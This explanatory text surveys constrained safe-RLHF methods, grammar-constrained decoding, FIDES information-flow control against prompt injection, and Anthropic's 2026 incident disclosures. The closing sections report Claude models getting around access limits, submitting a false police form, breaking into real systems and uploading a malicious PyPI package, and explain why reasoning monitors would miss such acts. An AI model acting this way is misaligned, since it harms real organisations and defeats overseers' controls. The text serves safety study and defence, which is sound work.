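A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harm in one score. If somebody asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also far more harmful. Annotators who can choose only one response must decide how to weigh the two. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators about help and harm separately and turned harm into a constraint. Later methods keep this design and add proofs, some about harm as scored by a learned model and others about harm as judged by people. Most of the proofs cover only the average response, and only for prompts like those used in training or testing.

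### Separate labels for help and harm

For each pair of responses, annotators chose the more helpful one and, independently, the more harmful one. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harm, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

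The helpfulness choices train a reward model r. The harm choices and safety labels train a cost model c, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they limit the average instead:

maximise expected r(x, y) subject to expected c(x, y) ≤ d

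This is a constrained MDP, which they solve with a Lagrange multiplier λ. The language model learns to raise r − λc, still with a charge for departing from the reference model, while λ follows a moving average of recent costs:

log(new λ) = log λ + α × λ × (average cost − d)

If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 5 above the limit, one update raises λ to about 1.22. λ keeps rising until the average cost meets the limit, and falls when the average is below the limit.

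Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had found to provoke harmful answers. On the paper's own evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

The changing multiplier also gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. In principle, a fixed weight could do as well, because the KL penalty gives each value of λ a single optimal policy, as the entropy bonus did for the robot. The only difficulty is finding the right value.

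### Where the zero of the cost scale comes from

A limit of zero is useful only if a cost of zero marks the border between safe and unsafe responses, and comparisons cannot establish this. Suppose a cost model gives two responses to a prompt costs of 1 and 3. The usual preference formula then predicts that annotators will pick the second as more harmful in 88% of comparisons. Costs of −3 and −1 give the same prediction, but both responses then count as safe instead of unsafe. Adding the same amount to every cost for a prompt does not affect the comparisons, as with rewards, but it changes the average cost and so can decide whether a language model meets the limit.

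Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" remove this freedom. Dai and colleagues imagine a borderline response with a cost of zero, and treat the label "unsafe" as a judgment that a response is more harmful than the borderline one:

P(label is "unsafe") = 1/(1 + exp(−c))

If the two responses have costs of 1 and 3, annotators are predicted to label them unsafe 73% and 95% of the time. If the costs are −3 and −1, the predicted rates are 5% and 27%, so the annotators' labels show which pair of costs is right.

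Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can still outweigh the labels, since five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. In their example, this imbalance gives a safe response an unsafe cost of about 0.1, because annotators find it more harmful than an even safer response with a cost of −0.9. However, Dai and colleagues' published loss function counts a response's label once for every comparison it appears in. With that weighting, the response's cost is −0.45, which is on the safe side, and adding more responses doesn't change this.

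Their evidence about the finished cost model is more convincing. The model rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the answer mentioned lock picking. It marked only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe. A classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained on 2,500 labelled examples, without comparisons, marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those judgments.

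### A safe average can hide unsafe responses

Suppose that 1% of prompts produce responses with a cost of 50 and the rest produce responses with a cost of −1. The average cost is 0.01 × 50 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.49, so the language model meets a limit of zero on average cost. The multiplier then falls, and training puts more weight on helpfulness, even for the harmful 1%. If the harmless responses became safer, with a cost of −2, the harmful share could rise to 3.8% without breaking the limit.

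A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limited the robot's probability of failure, but only because the count is never negative. If costs can be negative, a limit on the expected cost does not by itself limit the probability of failure.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". They started from a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging, so safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. In the example above, the average becomes 0.5 instead of −0.49.

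The new average is zero only if no response has a positive cost. Peng and colleagues prove that raising the penalty on it without limit is equivalent to imposing the constraint on every response. In practice they cap the penalty, and a language model gives nearly every response some probability, so the trained model does not inherit this guarantee. It did produce fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF when both started from Alpaca-7B:

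| Training | Average learned cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for safety | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

The Safe RLHF model's average is far below zero, but more than 9% of its responses score above zero. The two right-hand columns mostly cover different prompts, which may explain part of the difference between them. Still, RePO trained against the cost model in the third column, so GPT-4 is a more independent judge.

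Pandit and colleagues also replace negative values with zero, but only after averaging. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

with a fixed λ. In the 1% example, the average is already below the limit, so the penalty is zero. They state that the objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". Their classifier gives costs between 0 and 1, which leaves less room for compensation. If the average is at most 0.05, for instance, at most 10% of responses can have a cost above 0.5, the level at which they consider a response unsafe. With a limit of 0.5 on the average, however, half the responses could have a cost of 1.

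Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between −R and R. It states that if λ is at least R/ε, the optimal policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε, and its average reward is at least that of the best policy within the limit. One step of the proof works only for non-negative rewards. Suppose R = 1 and ε = 0.1, so λ = 10. A response exactly at the limit with a reward of −1 scores −1. A response that exceeds the limit by 0.15 and has a reward of 1 scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, so the optimal policy chooses it and exceeds the limit by more than ε. Doubling the minimum λ to 2R/ε repairs the theorem, but the theorem still leaves out the KL penalty used in training.

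The corrected guarantee applies to an exactly optimal policy's learned cost, averaged over the training prompts. In a human evaluation on 1,172 prompts, raters found the CS-RLHF model's response less harmful in 677 cases and the Safe RLHF model's in 455. A larger penalty can make a model less useful. With λ = 30, the classifier rated all test responses safe, but many had low helpfulness scores.

### A statistical test after training

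A training run can end above the limit, so an engineer needs to check the language model it produces. HC-RLHF, a method from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, reserves some prompts for this purpose. It trains a candidate under a constraint that adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average, which makes the candidate more likely to pass. The candidate then answers the m reserved prompts, and the engineer calculates an upper bound on its average cost:

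average cost + t × standard deviation/√m

The value of t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a large sample and an error probability δ of 0.1, it is about 1.28. The method returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise returns no model.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that their procedure has a probability of at most δ of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This bound applies to the whole procedure, so δ = 0.1 does not mean that 90% of responses are safe, or that a model that passes the safety test has a 90% chance of meeting the limit. If training produced only models slightly above the limit, nearly one in ten would pass the test, even though all of them exceed the limit.

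The guarantee applies to the learned cost, and HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, so the data does not establish that a cost of zero marks the border between safe and unsafe. The guarantee also applies to the average cost. The language model in the 1% example has a standard deviation of about 5.1 in cost, so in a typical test with 4,000 prompts, the upper bound on its average cost would be about −0.39, and it would pass.

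The proof also assumes that the average cost in the test follows a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong when the test is small and the harms are rare and severe. Suppose the harmful 1% of responses had a cost of 150, giving a true average of 0.51. A test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of these responses, in which case the model would pass. With 4,000 prompts, it would pass less than once in a thousand tests. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a bound that does not need the normal assumption, but it requires the engineer to know the range of possible costs.

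Finally, users' prompts must come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Someone who sends only prompts from the harmful 1% gets a harmful response every time. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and leave this problem for future work.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test and met the limit on a larger set of prompts. This result only just supports the 10% claim, because it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. Since every candidate met the limit, the trials provide no evidence that the test rejects candidates that exceed it. In another experiment, which trained Llama 3.2-3B once for each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

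### Setting the multiplier without retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the constraint when the model generates responses. For a given multiplier λ, the optimal policy weights the model's responses by exp((r − λc)/β), which is the previous section's weighting with r − λc in place of r.

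Raising λ never raises this policy's average cost, so a simple search finds the value that meets the limit. The search needs only a small set of prompts and scores for several responses to each. The paper also bounds the error in λ from using a limited sample.

Suppose the unchanged model gives a safe answer and an unsafe answer to a prompt equally often. The safe answer has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and the unsafe answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3. With β = 1, the odds of the unsafe answer are exp(2 − 4λ), so without a constraint (λ = 0) its probability is 88%. At λ = 0.77, the average cost is zero, which meets the limit exactly, but the policy still gives the unsafe answer 25% of the time.

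This calculation applies to a method that samples whole responses with exactly the optimal policy's probabilities. Chittepu and colleagues also apply it to best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but this only approximates those probabilities. In the example, best-of-N with N = 10 would give the unsafe answer about one time in a thousand. With other rewards and costs, it could exceed the limit. For methods that steer the model one token at a time, Chittepu and colleagues call the multiplier a heuristic, because computing the exact probabilities would require summing over all possible continuations.

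The guarantee again covers only the average learned cost, and the multiplier may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those used in the search. In the paper's experiments, best-of-N performed best among the methods that leave the weights unchanged and came close to models that were trained further.

Best-of-N can also provide a guarantee for individual responses. Pandit and colleagues prove that if at least one of the N candidates is within the cost limit and the penalty is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. As before, the penalty must be twice as large if rewards can be negative. Ten candidates will include a safe one with probability 99.9% if the model answers the prompt safely half the time, but only 65% if it does so one time in ten. This guarantee can hold for any prompt, but it still depends on the learned cost.

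### Guarantees about harm as people judge it

Two other methods have proven limits on harm, as judged by people. Both assume that each response has a true cost or safety score, and that a known formula links that score to the probability that people will call the response safe.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, extend direct preference optimization to problems with a constraint. They first fit a language model to comparisons of helpfulness. For each value of the multiplier, they then fit a second language model to comparisons of harm, using the first as a source of helpfulness scores. The method therefore needs no separate reward or cost model. To update the multiplier, annotators judge whether sampled responses are safe. If a share p of them call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is

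log(p/(1 − p))

which is zero when annotators split evenly and 2.2 when 90% call the response unsafe.

Du and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average true cost exceeds zero by at most a bounded error. This guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the training rounds, not to the final policy. The error shrinks with more training rounds, more safety judgments, and comparisons that cover the relevant responses, but it grows with the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so the bound has no practical value for a real language model.

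The experiments used simpler versions of the algorithm that the theorem does not cover. These versions either kept the multiplier fixed or updated it using a learned cost model. Learned reward and cost models rated the new method best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, but rated the original Safe RLHF model higher on prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim to keep every policy's average harmlessness score above a threshold throughout training. This matters because people evaluating half-trained models see their responses. The objective includes a multiple of the logarithm of the margin between the score and the threshold. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero.

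At each step, the algorithm estimates the margin from people's judgments of whether responses are safe, then uses a value lower than the estimate to be cautious. To decide how to update the language model, it makes small random changes to the parameters and asks people to compare the responses before and after each change. It then limits the size of the update so that plausible errors in these estimates can't take the policy past the threshold.

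Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training, including those with the small random changes, meets the limit. The designer must start from a policy with a known safety margin. The limit applies to the average over a fixed distribution of prompts, so annotators may still see individual harmful responses.

The number of human judgments grows roughly as

1/ε⁸ + n⁵/ε⁷

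where n is the number of trained parameters and ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the first term does not depend on n. Ignoring constant factors, however, the first term is larger only when ε is below 1/n⁵, which is 10⁻¹⁰ for a model with just 100 parameters. For a full language model, the second term would require an impossible number of judgments.

In tests on a synthetic problem and a language model task, the method stayed within the limit throughout training. A method with a changing multiplier came closer to the best possible reward but repeatedly broke the limit.

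## Enforcing limits around a language model

The training methods in the previous section can make a harmful response rare, but no finite penalty makes it impossible. The software around a language model can block some outputs and actions completely. The model only calculates a probability for each possible next token. Other programs choose the token, carry out the actions specified in the finished text, and connect the computer to a network. A limit in one of those programs holds regardless of the reward used to train the model, just as a safety filter protects a robot regardless of its reward.

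### Formats that a model cannot break

Constrained decoding limits which tokens a language model can choose. Engineers write a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid texts, such as all programs in a programming language or all correctly completed forms. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a checker marks every token in the vocabulary with a 1 or a 0 before the model chooses each token. The decoder gives tokens marked 0 a probability of zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.

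*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines which tokens are valid. After a text x, a token v is valid if

some continuation y makes x + v + y a valid text

The checker therefore has to look ahead to the end of the text. Unfinished texts that can still become valid correspond to the viability kernel, and a decoder that adds only valid tokens never leaves this set. If the checker is exact, every text the decoder completes follows the grammar. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that this doesn't guarantee that the text will end or that its content will be correct. For example, a model can keep adding words to a free-text field until it reaches its length limit.

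If a language model steers the robot at the junction and the grammar allows only the outputs "road" and "wait", the robot never takes the shortcut, even if training taught the model to prefer it. In a booking form, a grammar can ensure that the arrival date is a real date, but not that it is the date the customer asked for.

Forcing a format can also change the meaning of an answer. *GrammarRL* (2026) explains that the checker considers only whether a token can lead to a valid text, not how likely the model is to write that text. Suppose somebody asks whether a mushroom is edible, and the grammar allows only "Yes." or "No." Without the grammar, the model would begin with "Yes" 90% of the time, but it would stop there in only 1% of those cases and nearly always continue with "but only after boiling." It would begin with "No" 10% of the time and stop there in 90% of those cases. The model would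 therefore write "No." ten times as often as "Yes." (9% against 0.9%). The constrained decoder nevertheless answers "Yes." 90% of the time, because it chooses the first word without accounting for how the model would have continued.

*GrammarRL* trains the model with the grammar in place and rewards complete outputs. With a good reward, the model in the mushroom example could learn that beginning with "Yes" leads to a bad answer. The grammar guarantees the format from the first training step, but the quality of the answer still depends on the reward and on how well training works.

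### Permissions for agents

A language model agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "read my email" or "make a payment". The model writes a request to use a tool, and a separate program decides whether to run it. The simplest permission system is a list of the tools available for a task. If the list doesn't include a payment tool, the agent can't make a payment, whatever it writes.

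Such a list is not enough for an assistant that has to both read and send email. Anyone can email it instructions, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection. Training a model to ignore such instructions can make attacks succeed less often, but it can't guarantee that they fail.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that enforces fixed rules about where data may go. Every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it comes from a trusted source and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if all of its parts are, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

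Before each tool runs, a program compares the labels with two kinds of rule:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the request.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

With these rules alone, an agent becomes almost useless once it has read an email, because everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. FIDES stores the emails in memory and gives the planning model only a name for them, such as "emails_0". The planning model calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored emails, and then requests a tool call to send the stored summary to the colleague. The planning model never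 receives the emails' text, so nothing in them can change its choice of tool or recipient. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same separation in another well-known design, CaMeL.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the emails, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. The second model can then answer under a grammar that allows only "true" or "false". A malicious sender can still choose which answer the planning model sees, but can't pass it an instruction. The designer has to decide whether that much influence is acceptable.

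### What FIDES guarantees and what it costs

The formal guarantee is that, for any given sequence of tool calls by the agent, changing the secret data would not change anything outsiders can see. The agent therefore can't copy a secret into a public message.

However, the agent's choice of calls can still reveal secret information. Suppose it reads a confidential decision about a pay rise, then sends a message containing no secrets to Ann if the answer is yes and to Ben if it is no. Anyone who sees which of them got the message learns the decision. Costa and colleagues say that preventing this would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret. The guarantee also does not cover information revealed by clues such as timing.

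Under the rule about trusted data, an email can still cause the second model to write a false summary, because the rule protects the choice of action and not the accuracy of the text. The rule also assumes that the user's instructions, the tool descriptions and the labels are trustworthy. If the planning model misinterprets the user's instructions and requests deletion of the wrong file, the rule allows it because no untrusted data influenced the request.

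Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and 36 goals for attackers. The table shows the number of successful attacks, and how often agents based on GPT-4o completed their tasks when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without the rules | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
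| Ordinary agent with the rules | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with the rules | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Complete protection reduced average task completion across the four settings from 84% to 50%. Hiding untrusted text helped the agent complete more tasks under the rules, since the ordinary agent completed only 42% under them. But hiding text did not provide the guarantee, because 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES when the rules were switched off.

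The zeros in the table exclude a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks. In some of them the rules had blocked the attacker's action, while in others the attack only changed some text or led to an action that the rules allow. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An engineer has to choose labels without knowing what attackers will do. The experiment therefore confirms that the rules work when the labels are right, but it did not test whether engineers can choose the right labels.

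Better models should recover some of the lost performance. With OpenAI's o1, a later model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The rules themselves cause other failures. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are designed to prevent when the file is untrusted.

### Limits fitted to examples

Grammars and permissions work only for limits that someone can write down exactly. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) argue that safety limits on language are too complex and context-dependent to specify by hand, so their method learns them from texts labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

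As a language model reads or writes a text, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. The method turns these numbers into features f and learns several inequalities of the form

φ · f ≤ ξ

where φ is a list of weights and ξ a threshold. A text counts as safe if it satisfies all of them. When a response violates one, the method looks for the smallest change to the internal numbers that satisfies them all again, and the model continues from there. This closely resembles the barrier filter for robots, except that the barrier filter's inequality comes from a model of the robot's motion, while here a learning algorithm fits the inequalities to examples.

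The method grew out of a result that does guarantee safety if costs are weighted sums of known features and several policies are known to meet every cost limit. Any policy whose expected features are an average of theirs then also meets the limits, because an average of numbers below a limit is also below it. But the usual way to compute this safe set becomes impossibly slow when there are many features. With N examples of d features each, the time grows like N to the power d/2, which is about 10¹⁵⁰ for 1,000 examples of 100 features. Chen and colleagues replaced this calculation with a classifier that separates safe examples from unsafe ones, which removes the guarantee.

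The classifier's test accuracy was between 84% and 91%, depending on the language model. If a classifier with 91% accuracy makes mistakes equally often on safe and unsafe texts, it accepts nine of every hundred unsafe texts. The correction is also approximate, because the experiments used only a few steps of a Lagrangian method to find it. Even an exact correction would only guarantee that the numbers satisfy the inequalities, not that the response is harmless.

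Such a method can still be worth using. In tests with nine kinds of attack on three small models, attacks succeeded much less often with it than with most alternatives, and the models kept their scores on a general knowledge test. These results are the same kind of evidence as the measured harm rates for Safe RLHF, and they apply to attacks like those tested.

### What a program can check before the act

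"Do not open this network connection" is easy to enforce because the request contains the address, which a program can check against a list before the connection opens. "Do not give harmful advice" is harder to enforce because the harm depends on facts outside the text. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be good advice for an adult and dangerous for a small child. A program given only that sentence must treat both cases alike, so it will get at least one wrong. It can guess better with more of the conversation, but users may leave out or misstate relevant facts.

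The rule "Do not deceive" is at least as hard to enforce. Whether a statement deceives depends on what is true, what the model represents as true and what the listener will conclude. A model can mislead someone with a true sentence, or say something false by honest mistake. A program that enforces the rule has to estimate all three factors, and it will sometimes be wrong.

When no program can check a rule, a designer can often replace it with a broader one that a program can check. For example, no program can reliably recognise every malicious instruction, so FIDES forbids consequential actions under the influence of any untrusted text. Similarly, a medical chatbot could avoid wrong doses by never stating a dose, and an agent without an outgoing email tool can't deceive anybody by email. Like a car's safety filter that assumes weaker brakes than the car has, the broader rule is certain to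 block the harmful behaviour but also blocks some harmless behaviour. For a chatbot whose purpose is to give advice, the only broad rule that guarantees no harmful advice may be one that forbids all advice.

### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Two disclosures by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provide evidence for and against relying on enforcement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around limits on access to data and web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact.

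Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one of the forms to the police, writing about a homicide, "I may have information regarding this case", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The information was false. A program can enforce "submit no forms" but not "submit no false information", which would require determining what the model had seen.

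Anthropic chose a broad rule of this kind and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that the company will keep it off until it is confident that it can control its agents, and that it considers alignment training not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. This supports the case for enforcement, since training had not taught the models to stop when they met a restriction. The proof for a safety filter assumes that every action passes through the filter, but the restrictions the models got around covered only some routes.

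The September disclosure shows that enforcement can also fail. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

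A network block gives certainty only if it is in place, and Anthropic had trouble finding out where it was missing. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of tests that might have had internet access, but missed another set that also did. The company found the fourth incident in that set and then widened the search to about 481 million records.

Anthropic calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense" and wants Claude to behave well when the other layers fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on in its own tests of Mythos 5, so those tests show how the model behaved without this layer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet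 access on by default.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the overall rate of harm only if the layers fail independently, and in the September incidents they probably did not. If isolation failed in one test in 100 and the model overstepped in 9 runs out of 43, multiplying would predict harm in about one test in 480. But wherever isolation failed, the statement that there was no internet access was false, and Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. The failure of isolation may thus have made the model's own restraint less reliable.

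The same reasoning would also have defeated a third layer, one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught these behaviours, and the classifiers in one of its products would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

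Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a live classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier is learned and can make mistakes, but engineers don't need it to check whether a test machine can reach the internet. They can try to connect from inside the environment before the model starts, and cancel the test if the connection succeeds.
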